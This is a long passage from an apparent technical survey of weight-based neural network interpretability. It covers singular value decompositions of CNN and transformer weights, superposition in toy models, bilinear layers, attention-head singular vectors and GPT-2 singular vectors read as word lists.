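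In the first fully connected layer of the MNIST network, the synthetic pictures for the two largest singular values contained an S-shaped curve and a figure of eight. In the seventh convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, pictures associated with animals had softer edges than those associated with vehicles. The pictures for a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet were sharper and tended to be easier to interpret. In its 11th layer, one singular vector was significant for two photographs of dogs, and an overlay showed which parts of the photographs resembled that vector's synthetic picture.

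The direction that a layer amplifies most was often one of the least informative. Brown, one of the researchers, later wrote in an online comment that it was systematically less interpretable than the others. In several layers of the ImageNet network, this direction encoded something like the texture of fur or hair, which is common to many classes. A feature that many classes share can be very important to a network but explain little about how the network tells those classes apart.

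Brown also found singular directions "at times more interpretable" than neurons, but this judgement was informal, as were the descriptions of the pictures. The researchers did not test whether people could predict a direction's responses to new images, a test Borowski and colleagues ran for neurons. They also did not remove directions to see whether the network got worse at recognizing the classes linked to them.

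### Spectral neurons and the links between them

Praggastis and colleagues decomposed each layer separately. Meller and Berkouk (2023), in *Singular Value Representation*, used the same flattening but asked how the singular vectors of one layer line up with those of the next. They call each term of a layer's SVD a "spectral neuron", although it usually combines many ordinary neurons. Each spectral neuron reads along v and writes along u. The strength of the link from a spectral neuron in one layer to one in the next is

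(v · u)²

where u is the first one's output direction and v is the second one's input direction. The link is 1 if the two directions coincide, apart from sign, and 0 if they are perpendicular. It does not depend on the singular values.

Interpreting a link requires knowing how strong it would be by chance. If the coordinates are rotated so that one of two random directions in n-dimensional space lies along the first axis, the link is the square of the other direction's first entry. The squares of all n entries add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same expected value, so the expected link is 1/n. For large n, the link multiplied by n has approximately the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. A researcher can use this distribution to set a threshold that random links would exceed only at a chosen rate.

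In a convolutional layer, the input direction v has a separate vector of channel weights for each of the k² filter positions. Meller and Berkouk sum the squared inner products of these vectors with u, and the chance level becomes 1 divided by the number of channels between the layers.

They first applied the method to a fully connected MNIST network with three hidden layers of 40 neurons each and an accuracy of 94 percent. The chance level between hidden layers is 1/40, or 0.025. They drew only links above a threshold of about 0.052, which 15 percent of random links would exceed. About 240 of the 1,600 possible links between two hidden layers would therefore pass by chance, so a single link that passes means little.

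Before training, the significant links between spectral neurons were scattered at random. After training, the spectral neurons with large singular values were strongly linked to one another, while those with small singular values had weaker, apparently random links. When Meller and Berkouk removed the weakly linked neurons, accuracy changed by no more than about 1 percent, which was within the range of random fluctuation.

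This test confirms that the network uses few of its dimensions, but it is weaker evidence about the links. The weakly linked directions also had the smallest singular values, so removing them is an ordinary compression of the weights. One would have to compare directions with similar singular values but different links to find out whether the links add anything.

Meller and Berkouk also trained networks of different widths on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They estimated the size of the strongly linked block by finding where the running total of the links most exceeded the total expected by chance. The block was hardly larger in networks with wider layers, provided the layers were already wide enough.

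### A chain through VGG's layers

In VGG networks trained on ImageNet, Meller and Berkouk found a chain of strong links between spectral neurons with high singular values in consecutive deep layers. They call this chain a "super-feature". It appeared in all four sizes they examined, with 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers. Its maps seemed to highlight the outline of the main object in a photograph.

They checked this by applying a Sobel filter, a simple formula that finds sharp changes in brightness, to 1,000 photographs, one from each category. In the layers they tested, from the sixth to the tenth, the map for the largest singular value resembled the filter's output more than the maps for other singular values did. This supports the description, although other simple properties, such as local contrast, might match the map equally well.

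Brown had described the leading directions of VGG-16 as fur or hair, in layers that overlap with this range. Both descriptions may fit the same directions. A direction that responds to edges gives its largest total signal when fine edges cover the whole image, and such an image could easily look like fur. In photographs, where a few strong edges surround an object, the same direction would trace the object's outline. If so, the synthetic image shows an extreme case of what the direction responds to, and the maps show how it more usually responds.

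The pattern was different in VGG networks trained with batch normalisation, where Meller and Berkouk found significant links between the spectral neurons with the *smallest* singular values. A layer barely transmits these directions, so there is no obvious reason for them to align from one layer to the next.

Meller and Berkouk compared the second and third layers of VGG-19. They flattened the third layer's weights in a second way, grouping the filter positions with the output instead of the input. The links between the layers formed three blocks, two of which had negligible singular values, and each ordinary neuron in the second layer belonged clearly to one block. They inferred that the neurons in the two weak blocks could be removed without changing the network's behaviour, and suggested that these blocks were traces of features the network had discarded during training.

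Other researchers had found unused neurons in such networks by recording activations, whereas this method needs only the weights. However, batch normalisation can scale a weak channel back up, and Meller and Berkouk left out its scaling factors when they compared the networks with and without batch normalisation. Removing the neurons and measuring accuracy would settle whether the network uses them.

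### The missing nonlinear function

The main objection to both methods is that they leave out the nonlinear function between layers. Praggastis and colleagues avoid part of the problem because they compute signals from the inputs a layer receives, after all the earlier ReLUs. But their analysis does not follow a signal through the next ReLU. Meller and Berkouk's graph leaves out every ReLU, along with the shifts and pooling between layers.

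A link can therefore be 0 even when a signal passes. In the two-neuron layer from the first section, ReLU turned a signal along the difference direction into one with an equal component along the sum direction. If the next layer reads along the sum direction, it receives part of that signal even though the link is 0. A link can also be 1 when no signal passes, because ReLU removes all of a spectral neuron's output if it is negative on every ordinary neuron and nothing offsets it.

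Meller and Berkouk point out a more general problem. Replacing the nonlinear function with one that rotates the activations, applies ReLU and rotates them back would usually make the network compute something quite different, but its graph would stay the same. The graph therefore cannot show which directions ReLU acts on, although Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment suggests that this choice strongly affects which directions people can interpret.

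Meller and Berkouk accept that the graph cannot be used to calculate the network's output, and they are surprised that it reveals any structure at all. The chain through VGG and the blocks in VGG-19 show that the weights of neighbouring layers are related. Confirming that a signal takes the route suggested by the links requires following it through the real network.

### Whether ReLU passes mainly the strong directions

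Praggastis and colleagues reply that ReLU lets through only signals aligned with the largest singular values. They base this on Dittmer, King and Maass (2018), in *Singular Values for ReLU Layers*, who wrote a ReLU layer without shifts as

ReLU(Wx) = D U S Vᵀ x

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is active on the input x and a 0 for each that is not. They then asked how well a matrix L with at most k singular terms can replace W, if ReLU follows both. Their measure is the largest error over all inputs of length at most 1:

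max ‖ReLU(Wx) − ReLU(Lx)‖

ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the lowest possible error is no higher than it would be without ReLU. In experiments with small random matrices, it was often much lower. The paper concludes that only a few singular directions matter greatly to a layer's output.

They also removed singular terms one at a time from a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, retraining at intervals. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy started at about 52 percent and stayed near 50 percent until the three layers were down to 18, 8 and 6 terms.

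This supports a more limited claim than Praggastis and colleagues make. Leaving out a weak direction causes only a small error, with or without ReLU. It does not follow that ReLU blocks weak directions and passes strong ones, because ReLU acts on the sign of each neuron's total. In the two-neuron layer, the input (3, 1) gives the strong signal (6, 6) and the weak signal (1, −1). Both totals are positive, so ReLU passes the weak signal in full. The input (−1, −1) lies entirely along the strong direction, but both totals are negative, so ReLU removes the whole signal.

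The experiments also used small, fully connected networks, and retraining let the remaining directions compensate for those removed. Dittmer and colleagues note that their measure of error has no obvious equivalent of the singular vectors. Their results are a reason to study the strong directions first, but they do not show that those directions keep their meaning after ReLU.

### One decomposition for each input

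A ReLU network is linear as long as the same neurons stay active. For a given image, one can delete every inactive neuron, and the remaining ones pass on their weighted sums unchanged. The whole path from the pixels to a neuron then reduces to one weighted sum plus a constant. Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2019), in *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability*, used this to include the effect of ReLU exactly. For a neuron with the value a(x) before its own ReLU, they write

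a(x) = ŵ · x + b̂

where the weights ŵ and the constant b̂ change whenever a neuron switches on or off. The weights are the derivatives of a with respect to the pixels, so standard software can compute them.

In the two-neuron layer, the original matrix applies to all inputs that activate both neurons. The input (1, −1) leaves neuron B inactive, so the matrix for that input has rows (2, 1) and (0, 0). Its only singular direction with a non-zero singular value is (2, 1)/√5, which is neuron A's best input. The same layer therefore has different singular vectors for different inputs.

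To find patterns in an image, Szymanski and colleagues divide each neuron's value among the pixels. They measure each pixel from the nearest point at which the neuron's value would be 0 under the current weights. The algebra then simplifies, and the share of pixel j is

a(x) ŵⱼ² / ‖ŵ‖²

so a neuron's value is divided in proportion to the squared weights. The shares of all the neurons in a layer form a matrix with one column per neuron, and its SVD gives a set of perpendicular patterns over the pixels. Each neuron combines the same patterns in different proportions. For a photograph of baseballs that VGG-16 misclassified as a crayfish, for instance, one can see which patterns contributed most to each of the two categories.

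Szymanski and colleagues tested whether the patterns depend on what a network has learned. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and compared its patterns with those of an untrained copy and a copy trained on random labels. The strongest pattern was very similar in all three and seemed to reflect the input image. The next two patterns differed much more across the networks, almost as much as explanations based directly on derivatives. As with the fur-like direction in VGG-16, the largest singular value did not identify the most informative direction.

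They also argue that inactive neurons deserve attention, since something in the image must have switched them off. On average, 48 percent of VGG-16's neurons were inactive on ImageNet photographs, counting each position separately. When they decomposed only the inactive neurons of the small network, the patterns showed fine details of the images that methods tracing only the active path would miss.

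Switched projections address the objection about ReLU, but the patterns they produce are specific to one image. A slightly different image may switch some neurons on or off and change the patterns. To learn what a layer does in general, one would have to repeat the decomposition for many images and find what the results have in common, which makes the method depend on data again.

### Networks without the nonlinear function

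Another solution is to build networks that a weight decomposition can describe exactly. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) studies bilinear layers, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input. The SwiGLU layers in many language models do the same, but pass one of the sums through a nonlinear function first. A bilinear layer is still nonlinear because of the multiplication, but it can be analyzed with linear algebra.

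If a neuron has the weights w and z, its activation is (w · x)(z · x), which is a sum of products of pairs of inputs. Any weighted combination of such neurons can be written as xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix. Like every symmetric matrix, Q has perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that it only stretches or reverses, and the output becomes

xᵀQx = λ₁(q₁ · x)² + λ₂(q₂ · x)² + …

where the q's are the eigenvectors, with length 1, and the λ's are the factors by which Q stretches them. Each term depends on one direction only, and the sum is exactly what the layer computes. The arbitrary sign of an eigenvector no longer matters, because squaring removes it.

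For example, a neuron that computes x₁x₂ has the eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with λ = ½ and λ = −½. For the input (3, 1), the squared components along these eigenvectors are 8 and 2, so the formula gives ½ · 8 − ½ · 2 = 3, the product of 3 and 1.

This decomposition requires an output direction. In a network with one bilinear layer, Pearce and colleagues used, for each MNIST digit, the direction that raises that digit's score. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different places, and the next two detected the lower part. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit barely reduced accuracy. When they retrained the network from other random initializations, the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to 0.9 with the originals.

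When the network was trained without added noise, some eigenvectors were concentrated on isolated pixels near the edge of the image. Without running the network on any images, Pearce and colleagues used this flaw to construct patterns that made it misread digits. In another test, a network had to classify images by whether they resembled either a particular "1" or its negative. The strongest eigenvector showed the target digit, so the weights alone revealed the rule.

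Bilinear layers appear to reduce performance only slightly. Pearce and colleagues trained small language models on the same amount of text and obtained a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. They also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion weights by gradually removing its nonlinear function, which raised its loss by about 0.05.

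The method does not explain VGG-16 or any other network that already has ReLUs, unless someone retrains it. The decomposition is also exact for only one layer, because two bilinear layers in a row multiply up to four inputs together, which a single matrix cannot represent. In deeper networks, Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from SAEs, which have to be trained on data. Eigenvectors are also perpendicular, so, like principal components, they can mix features whose directions are not perpendicular.

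In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) extended the approach to convolutional layers. They flattened patches much as Praggastis and colleagues did, so that each eigenvector can be reshaped into a filter. They applied it to a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards cheese. Bilinear versions of the network played this and three other games about as well as a version with ReLU.

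Their network solved mazes normally with only two eigenvectors left for each channel, but this result is weaker than it looks. A channel that multiplies two filters has at most two eigenvectors with non-zero λ, so nothing had been removed. The last layer was a better test because each action there has many eigenvectors. Keeping only the strongest one for each action preserved a success rate of nearly 100 percent.

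Oozeer and colleagues found it hard to interpret the network from its weights alone, even with an exact decomposition. The images that most activated an eigenvector were usually uninformative. They made more progress using data from 4,000 mazes. They trained a linear classifier to detect the cheese from a layer's activations, then decomposed the preceding layer towards the directions the classifier used. Brown had suggested that singular vectors might work better in transformers, where every block adds to a linear residual stream. Researchers have since tried data-free decompositions on language models and, in *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), on CLIP.

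## A small network whose features are known in advance

Nobody knows which features AlexNet or VGG-16 learned, so we can't check an interpretation of either network against the truth. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training tiny networks on artificial data in which every input number is a feature by definition. In these networks, we can see exactly where neurons and singular vectors fail to match the features, and under which conditions they do match.

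### Five features in two dimensions

The input x lists the strengths of n features. Each strength is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h = Wx and then tries to restore it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, and b contains a shift for each output. Training minimises the squared errors of the features, each weighted by the feature's importance.

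Without the ReLU, the best network stores only as many features as h has dimensions, giving the most important ones perpendicular directions and ignoring the rest. With the ReLU, how many features it stores depends on how sparse they are. For five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the network stored two features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. If the features are equally important and each is present 5 percent of the time, the pentagon is regular.

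If feature 1 lies along the first axis and the columns have length 1, W has these two rows:

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

(0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59, −0.95)

When only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, WᵀWx is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). ReLU removes the negative numbers, which leaves two false readings of 0.31 and a squared error of 0.19. By symmetry, the error is the same for each of the other features. A network that stored only two of the five features would lose the other three completely, so its average error would be 0.6. If it stored four features as two opposite pairs, it would lose only the fifth, and the average error would be 0.2.

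A negative b can reduce the false readings further, but it also weakens the true ones, so the network lengthens its columns to compensate. Removing the false readings entirely at strength 1 requires columns of length 1.20 and a b of −0.45. A feature with strength 0.5 then produces a reading of only 0.28. The trained networks end up with a b closer to zero.

The pentagon works badly when several features are present at once. The columns for features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the column for feature 2, so the two together produce the same h as a weak feature 2. No method that uses only h can tell these inputs apart. But when each feature is present 5 percent of the time, only 2.3 percent of inputs contain two or more, so these errors add little to the training loss.

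### What a single coordinate responds to

The first coordinate of h responds to the five features with weights 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so a neuron on this axis would be polysemantic. Rotating the axes would not change this, because a direction in the plane can be perpendicular to at most one of the five columns, so every axis responds to at least four features.

Among inputs with a single feature, two thirds of those that activate the first coordinate positively contain feature 2 or 5 rather than feature 1. The strongest activations don't show this, because features 2 and 5 together can raise the coordinate to 0.62 at most, so every input that raises it further contains feature 1. Anyone who looked only at the top inputs would conclude that the coordinate detects feature 1.

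Strictly speaking, this network has no neurons in its hidden layer, because no nonlinear function acts on h. The axes of h are as arbitrary as those of a transformer's residual stream. Multiplying W by any rotation O leaves the output unchanged, since (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW.

### What the SVD returns

The SVD does no better on the pentagon. The squares in each row of W add up to 2.5, and the two rows are perpendicular, so

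WWᵀ = 2.5 I

where I is the identity matrix. Both singular values are therefore √2.5, or about 1.58, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane are valid singular vectors. Software will return one such pair, but the choice reflects the algorithm and rounding errors rather than anything in the network.

Computing the principal components of recorded activations leads to the same result. If the features vary independently and with equal variance, the covariance matrix of h is a multiple of WWᵀ, so the activations have the same variance in every direction.

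A trained pentagon is never perfectly regular, and a small irregularity is enough to fix the singular vectors. If one column is 1 percent longer than the others, the first singular vector points exactly along it. If a different column had come out slightly longer, the vector would point along that one instead, though a researcher who knew the features might conclude from either match that the SVD had found a feature. The second singular vector matches no feature in either case, because no two columns of the pentagon are perpendicular.

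The matrix here has rank two, so the SVD could not return all five directions even with ideal singular values. It finds at most as many components as the rank of the matrix (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretability in Parameter Space*).

### Nearly equal singular values

Singular vectors can also be unstable in a matrix that stores no more features than it has dimensions. The matrix with 1.01 and 1.00 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the coordinate axes as its singular vectors. Replacing both zeros with 0.02 changes the output for an input of length 1 by at most 0.02. But the singular vectors turn by an angle θ with

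tan 2θ = 2 × 0.02 / (1.01 − 1.00) = 4

which makes θ about 38 degrees. The first singular vector moves from (1, 0) to (0.79, 0.62), so a direction that combined one neuron with nothing else now mixes two almost equally. If the diagonal entries had been 2 and 1, the same change would have turned the vectors by just over 1 degree.

Vu (2010), in *Singular vectors under random perturbation*, gives the general rule, which is due to Wedin. If a matrix changes by E, its first singular vector turns by an angle whose sine is at most

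C‖E‖ / (s₁ − s₂)

where C is a constant, ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E, and s₁ and s₂ are the two largest singular values of the original matrix. The gap between the singular values therefore matters as much as the size of the change. Vu also has a two-by-two example in which the vectors turn by 45 degrees however small the change is, because the gap shrinks with it. For random changes to a large matrix of low rank, Vu proved that a much smaller gap is enough to keep the first singular vector stable, provided its singular value is large enough.

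Training on slightly different data could easily change a weight matrix by more than the gap between two neighbouring singular values. The plane spanned by the two corresponding singular vectors can still be stable if both values are well separated from the others. Someone who finds two close singular values should therefore interpret the plane as a whole rather than label each vector separately.

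### Methods that can find all five directions

The activations have structure that their variances don't capture. Among the pentagon's inputs with at least one feature, 90 percent have exactly one, so most of their activation vectors lie along one of five rays, a pattern an SAE can use. In a comment published with the work of Elhage and colleagues, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge report that an SAE trained on sparse combinations of artificial features recovered directions almost identical to the true ones.

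Braun and colleagues instead split the weights into more pieces than the rank, which is the most an SVD can find. For the pentagon, the natural pieces are five matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. They add up to W, as the two SVD terms do, but an input with one feature needs only one of them, while it usually needs both SVD terms.

The method learns the pieces by training. One term of the loss requires them to add up to the original weights, another requires a few pieces to reproduce the network's output on each input, and a third penalises pieces of high rank. On the pentagon, the learned columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true ones, but were about 11 percent too short. Training was brittle in such a small space and needed a special adjustment. It was more reliable with 40 features in 10 dimensions, where the similarity was 0.996.

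Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method less computationally demanding and less sensitive to its settings. They start with rank-one pieces and train a small function for each to predict how necessary it is to the network's output on a given input. They then shrink the pieces predicted to be unnecessary by random amounts and train the rest to give the same output. This version also recovered the known features and avoided the shortened columns.

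Both versions need inputs as well as weights, and they have been demonstrated mostly on small networks. According to the 2026 review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, demonstrations of parameter decomposition are still smaller in scale than those of SAEs.

### An attention head that looks for chosen features

The pentagon's matrix stores all the features equally. The SVD is much more likely to find features in a matrix that uses only a few of them. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, added an attention head to the network of Elhage and colleagues to find out when this happens.

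An attention head compares one token, the query q, with several others, the keys k. It gives each key the score qᵀΩk, where Ω is a learned matrix, and the softmax function turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. In this model every token is a sum of features. The researchers chose pairs of features and trained the head to attend to a key when the query contained the first feature of a pair and the key contained the second. They also trained the network to reconstruct its inputs, so the features and the head developed together.

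In the first run, 20 features shared 10 dimensions. Without the head, the features formed ten pairs of opposite directions, spread so evenly that the SVD of W was again arbitrary. With the head and one target pair, Ω had a single large singular value. Its output direction u matched the feature sought in the query, and its input direction v matched the one sought in the key. The two target features also became perpendicular to all the others, so the remaining 18 shared eight dimensions.

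A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 target pairs, with target strengths falling from 26 to 7. All 40 target features aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the target strengths. In a smaller run with four pairs, the strongest pair aligned first, after about 1,500 training steps. The singular vector for the second pair settled at about step 4,000, and the feature then shifted abruptly.

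Singular vectors are perpendicular, so they can match several features only if those features are perpendicular too. Franco and colleagues proved that a penalty on overlap makes features perpendicular in a simplified case with one head and two features on each side. If the first pair of features is already aligned, the second becomes perpendicular to it, provided the head can score the pairs just as well that way. In a transformer, many heads and MLP blocks read the same residual stream, and it may be impossible to make the features that each of them uses perpendicular to all the others.

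The alignment held across different numbers of features, head sizes, balances between the two training goals and random starting points. It also held as features became rarer, until each was present in less than about 4 percent of tokens and the head had too few examples of the target pairs to learn from. But in every run with several pairs, their target strengths differed. With two perpendicular pairs of equal strength, Ω would have two equal singular values, and its singular vectors could be any rotation of the features, as in the pentagon.

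Franco and colleagues also gave the head more target pairs than it had dimensions. The strongest pairs each kept their own singular vector, while the weakest shared the last one. Such a head can confuse pairs that share a vector, because it also gives a high score to the query feature of one pair with the key feature of another.

### What the singular vector of a trained head represents

Franco and colleagues' first theorem gives the singular vectors of a head with one target pair, x₁ in the query and y₁ in the key. After training, Ω has rank one, and its singular vectors satisfy

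u ∝ Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and v ∝ Σ_Y⁻¹y₁

where ∝ means "points in the same direction as". The matrix Σ_X is the sum of xxᵀ over all the features that can occur in a query, and Σ_Y is the same sum for keys. If the features are spread evenly, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity matrix and u points exactly along x₁.

When they are not, u can point well away from the feature. Suppose queries can contain a target feature (1, 0) and a competitor (0.6, 0.8). Then Σ_X has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and

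Σ_X⁻¹(1, 0) = (1, −0.75)

which, scaled to length 1, is (0.8, −0.6). This vector is 37 degrees from the target and perpendicular to the competitor. It is a perfect filter, since it responds to the target and not at all to the competitor, but it is not the direction in which the network stores the target.

The difference matters in experiments that remove a direction. Removing (0.8, −0.6) from the target vector (1, 0) leaves (0.36, 0.48), which is the competitor with strength 0.6, so an experimenter who meant to delete the target would have replaced it with the competitor. Multiplying the singular vector by Σ_X recovers the target's direction, but computing Σ_X requires knowing all the features.

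In the pentagon, by contrast, a singular vector can point along a feature without being specific to it. The features are spread evenly, so a head trained to detect feature 1 would have a singular vector exactly along that feature. But the head would still respond to features 2 and 5 with 0.31, as the first coordinate does.

The theorem assumes that the features stay fixed while the head trains, that each occurs independently of the others, and that Σ_X and Σ_Y have inverses, which requires the features to span the whole space. The most important assumption concerns the target scores. Ideally, the target pair would score 1 and every other pair of features 0, but with more features than dimensions this is generally impossible. For the proof, Franco and colleagues therefore generate the targets from a "teacher" matrix, which they define as a multiple of

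(Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

They then prove that a head trained to copy the teacher's attention ends up with the same matrix. The assumptions therefore determine the form of the singular vectors. The choice is reasonable because this product is the least-squares approximation to the ideal scores, but a head trained on the ideal scores could end up with a somewhat different matrix. The simulations used the ideal scores, so they support the alignment in a case the proof doesn't cover.

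A second theorem covers features that are spread almost evenly, but its guarantee is too narrow for real networks. If Σ_X is written as a multiple of I + E, the bound is informative only when the largest singular value of E is below about 0.11, assuming that queries and keys are equally uneven. Franco and colleagues measured values from 10 to 55 in the language model GPT-2, using SAE directions in place of features.

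They therefore tested uneven features directly, by freezing the features of a ten-dimensional model, stretching them along a random direction and training only the head. Even when the stretching was close to the most extreme value in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between a target feature and its nearest singular vector stayed above 0.75. In ten dimensions, even a random direction has a similarity of about 0.6 with the nearest of ten perpendicular ones, so this match is weaker than it sounds. Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ_X improved the match considerably, as the first theorem predicts.

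Someone who doesn't know the features can still test one consequence of alignment. The SVD splits a head's score into a sum of terms sᵢ(q·uᵢ)(vᵢ·k). If each target pair has its own singular vectors and the tokens contain only one such pair, one term should account for most of the difference between the chosen key's score and the other keys' scores. In the toy model, this was true late in training but not early, and it was not true when the tokens contained no target pair. The researchers also looked for this pattern in the language models GPT-2 and Pythia.

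### Conditions that favour each method

Neurons are the better units when a nonlinear function acts on each of them and the features are common enough to get their own neurons. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When the features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, and the same network could contain both polysemantic and single-feature neurons.

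That network did not really need the extra ReLU, so they also trained one to compute the absolute value of each input, which does require it. Each feature takes two neurons if none are shared, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With 100 sparse features and only 40 neurons, the most important features tended to have dedicated neurons, while many of the other neurons combined one main feature with weaker ones.

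In one such arrangement, a neuron reads feature 1 with weight 2 and feature 2 with weight −½, and writes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2, respectively. An input of 1 on feature 1 activates the neuron four times as strongly as an input of −1 on feature 2, so its top inputs would show only feature 1. But the network also uses this neuron to compute the absolute value of feature 2, and a second neuron must suppress the large error that feature 1 causes in feature 2's output.

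Principal components work well for features that are dense or that occur together. When two features always appeared together and the network had room for only one, it stored their sum and dropped their difference, as principal component analysis would. In a larger network with two groups of features that occur together, the directions for features in the same group were nearly perpendicular. Principal components might therefore work well on a narrow set of inputs that involves only one group, even if they fail on the full range of inputs.

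How well the SVD of a weight matrix works depends more on how many features the matrix uses than on how many the layer stores. It works best when the matrix responds to no more features than its rank, those features are perpendicular to one another and to the layer's other features, and the matrix amplifies them by clearly different amounts. An attention head with a few specific functions might meet these conditions even when the residual stream it reads from holds far more features than it has dimensions. Only the last condition can be checked directly from the weights, by looking at the gaps between the singular values.

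When a network has many sparse features whose directions overlap, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a parameter decomposition is more suitable. Both methods need data that shows which features occur separately.

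## Singular vectors of GPT-2 medium read as lists of words

Researchers can interpret a direction in a language model without first finding inputs that activate it. At the end of a transformer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a direction in the residual stream by the same matrix shows which tokens' scores it raises most. In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the AI company Conjecture did this for the singular vectors of GPT-2 medium, a language model with 24 blocks and roughly 300 million weights. Many of the vectors gave lists of related words.

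### Word lists for single neurons

The unembedding matrix contains one vector for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the residual stream. GPT-2 medium has about 50,000 tokens and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers. The model uses the matrix only after the last block. But every block adds to the same stream, so researchers also applied the matrix halfway through the network to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. For the same reason, they later applied it to the weights.

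In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) treated the output of an MLP block as a sum of updates, one from each neuron. Each update is the neuron's activation times its fixed output vector. When the activation is positive, the vector determines which tokens the neuron promotes, and the size of the activation determines how strongly. They found that these vectors often promote concepts people can recognise, and used this to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost 50 percent.

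When Millidge and Black ran the code from a paper that read weights in this way, they found that the paper's coherent lists were unusual and that most neurons' lists mixed unrelated words. They concluded that neurons were the wrong units of analysis. They formed this impression by looking through examples, and their later counts cover only singular vectors, so there is no comparable figure for neurons.

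### Lists for singular vectors

Each MLP block in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons, an input matrix that maps the residual stream to the neurons, and an output matrix that maps the neurons back to the stream. An attention head's output-value (OV) matrix determines what the head copies from one token's vector to another's. This matrix is 1,024 by 1,024, but it has at most 64 nonzero singular values because all the information passes through 64 numbers inside the head.

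Millidge and Black computed the SVD of each matrix and kept the singular vectors with 1,024 entries. These are the reading directions v for an MLP's input matrix and the writing directions u for its output matrix. Both the u and v vectors of an OV matrix have this length. Millidge and Black then multiplied each kept vector by the unembedding matrix and sorted the tokens by score.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary consists of "fire" with the vector (1, 0), "the" with (0.2, 1) and "ice" with (−0.8, 0.6). The singular vector (1, 0) gives the tokens scores of 1, 0.2 and −0.8, so "fire" comes first in its list.

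A typical readable list has fifteen tokens that include "Pupp", "kitten", "dogs", "veterinarian" and "Cat". Some tokens are only the beginnings of words, because the vocabulary includes pieces of words. In head 10 of block 22, most of the leading vectors concern writing and media. The second vector's list is about writing, the third and fourth are about recordings, the fifth and sixth are about journals and newspapers, and the seventh is about social media, especially Twitter. Head 3 of the same block has equally clear lists on unrelated subjects, such as cold, rain, killing and animals. Many of the lists for head 2 contain only punctuation or have no apparent theme.

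The first singular vector of a matrix usually has no theme either. Its list tends to contain the most common tokens, such as "the" and the comma, or the rarest ones. Brown found the same weakness in VGG-16.

Millidge and Black judged 70 to 80 percent of the top 50 vectors in the later blocks to be highly interpretable. The method failed on the matrices that determine which tokens a head attends to. They suspect these matrices deal more with syntax and position than with word meanings.

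As a control, they applied the procedure to matrices of random numbers and found no themes. This makes it unlikely that people simply see themes in any list, but it doesn't show that singular vectors are better than other directions in the same matrix. If most of a head's vectors concern writing and media, random combinations of them might give lists on the same themes. We could then learn something about the head from the lists, but little about the individual vectors. Bau and colleagues made this kind of comparison on AlexNet by rotating a layer's neurons.

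Simpler methods can also produce readable lists. Latent semantic analysis, an older technique for searching documents, applies the SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document, and its singular vectors often have recognisable themes. The themes in GPT-2 may partly reflect which words occur together in its training text.

### Labels from people and from GPT-3

Millidge and Black counted the readable vectors among the first 40 singular vectors of the MLP input matrix in every block. Marking these 960 vectors as readable or unreadable took about six hours, or 22 seconds per vector. They marked a vector readable if about 70 to 80 percent of its tokens shared a theme. They marked it unreadable if its tokens had several distinct themes, and usually also if they had only a vague one.

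The share of readable vectors rose almost steadily with depth. In roughly the first five blocks, most lists were unreadable, although a few were as clear as those in late blocks. Others contained adverbs ending in "-ly", pronouns or fragments of words. Within a block, the first vector was usually unreadable, the next few were the clearest, and later vectors gave less coherent lists.

The people who labelled the lists had proposed the method and hoped to find themes. They could have reduced this bias by mixing in lists from neurons and random matrices and labelling each list without knowing its source.

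Labelling 50 vectors by hand for every attention head in GPT-2 medium would involve 19,200 lists and take about 100 hours, so Millidge and Black tried using GPT-3 to label vectors instead. In one prompt they asked what most of the words in a list had in common, and in a second they asked whether the answer was right. They did this for the first 30 vectors of both MLP matrices in every block of GPT-2 small, medium and large.

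In GPT-3's labels, the share of readable vectors also rose with depth, from 40–50 percent in early blocks to 80–90 percent in late ones. But it stayed at about 70–80 percent at every rank up to 30, whereas in the hand labels it rose and then fell with rank. Millidge and Black called this difference a major inconsistency.

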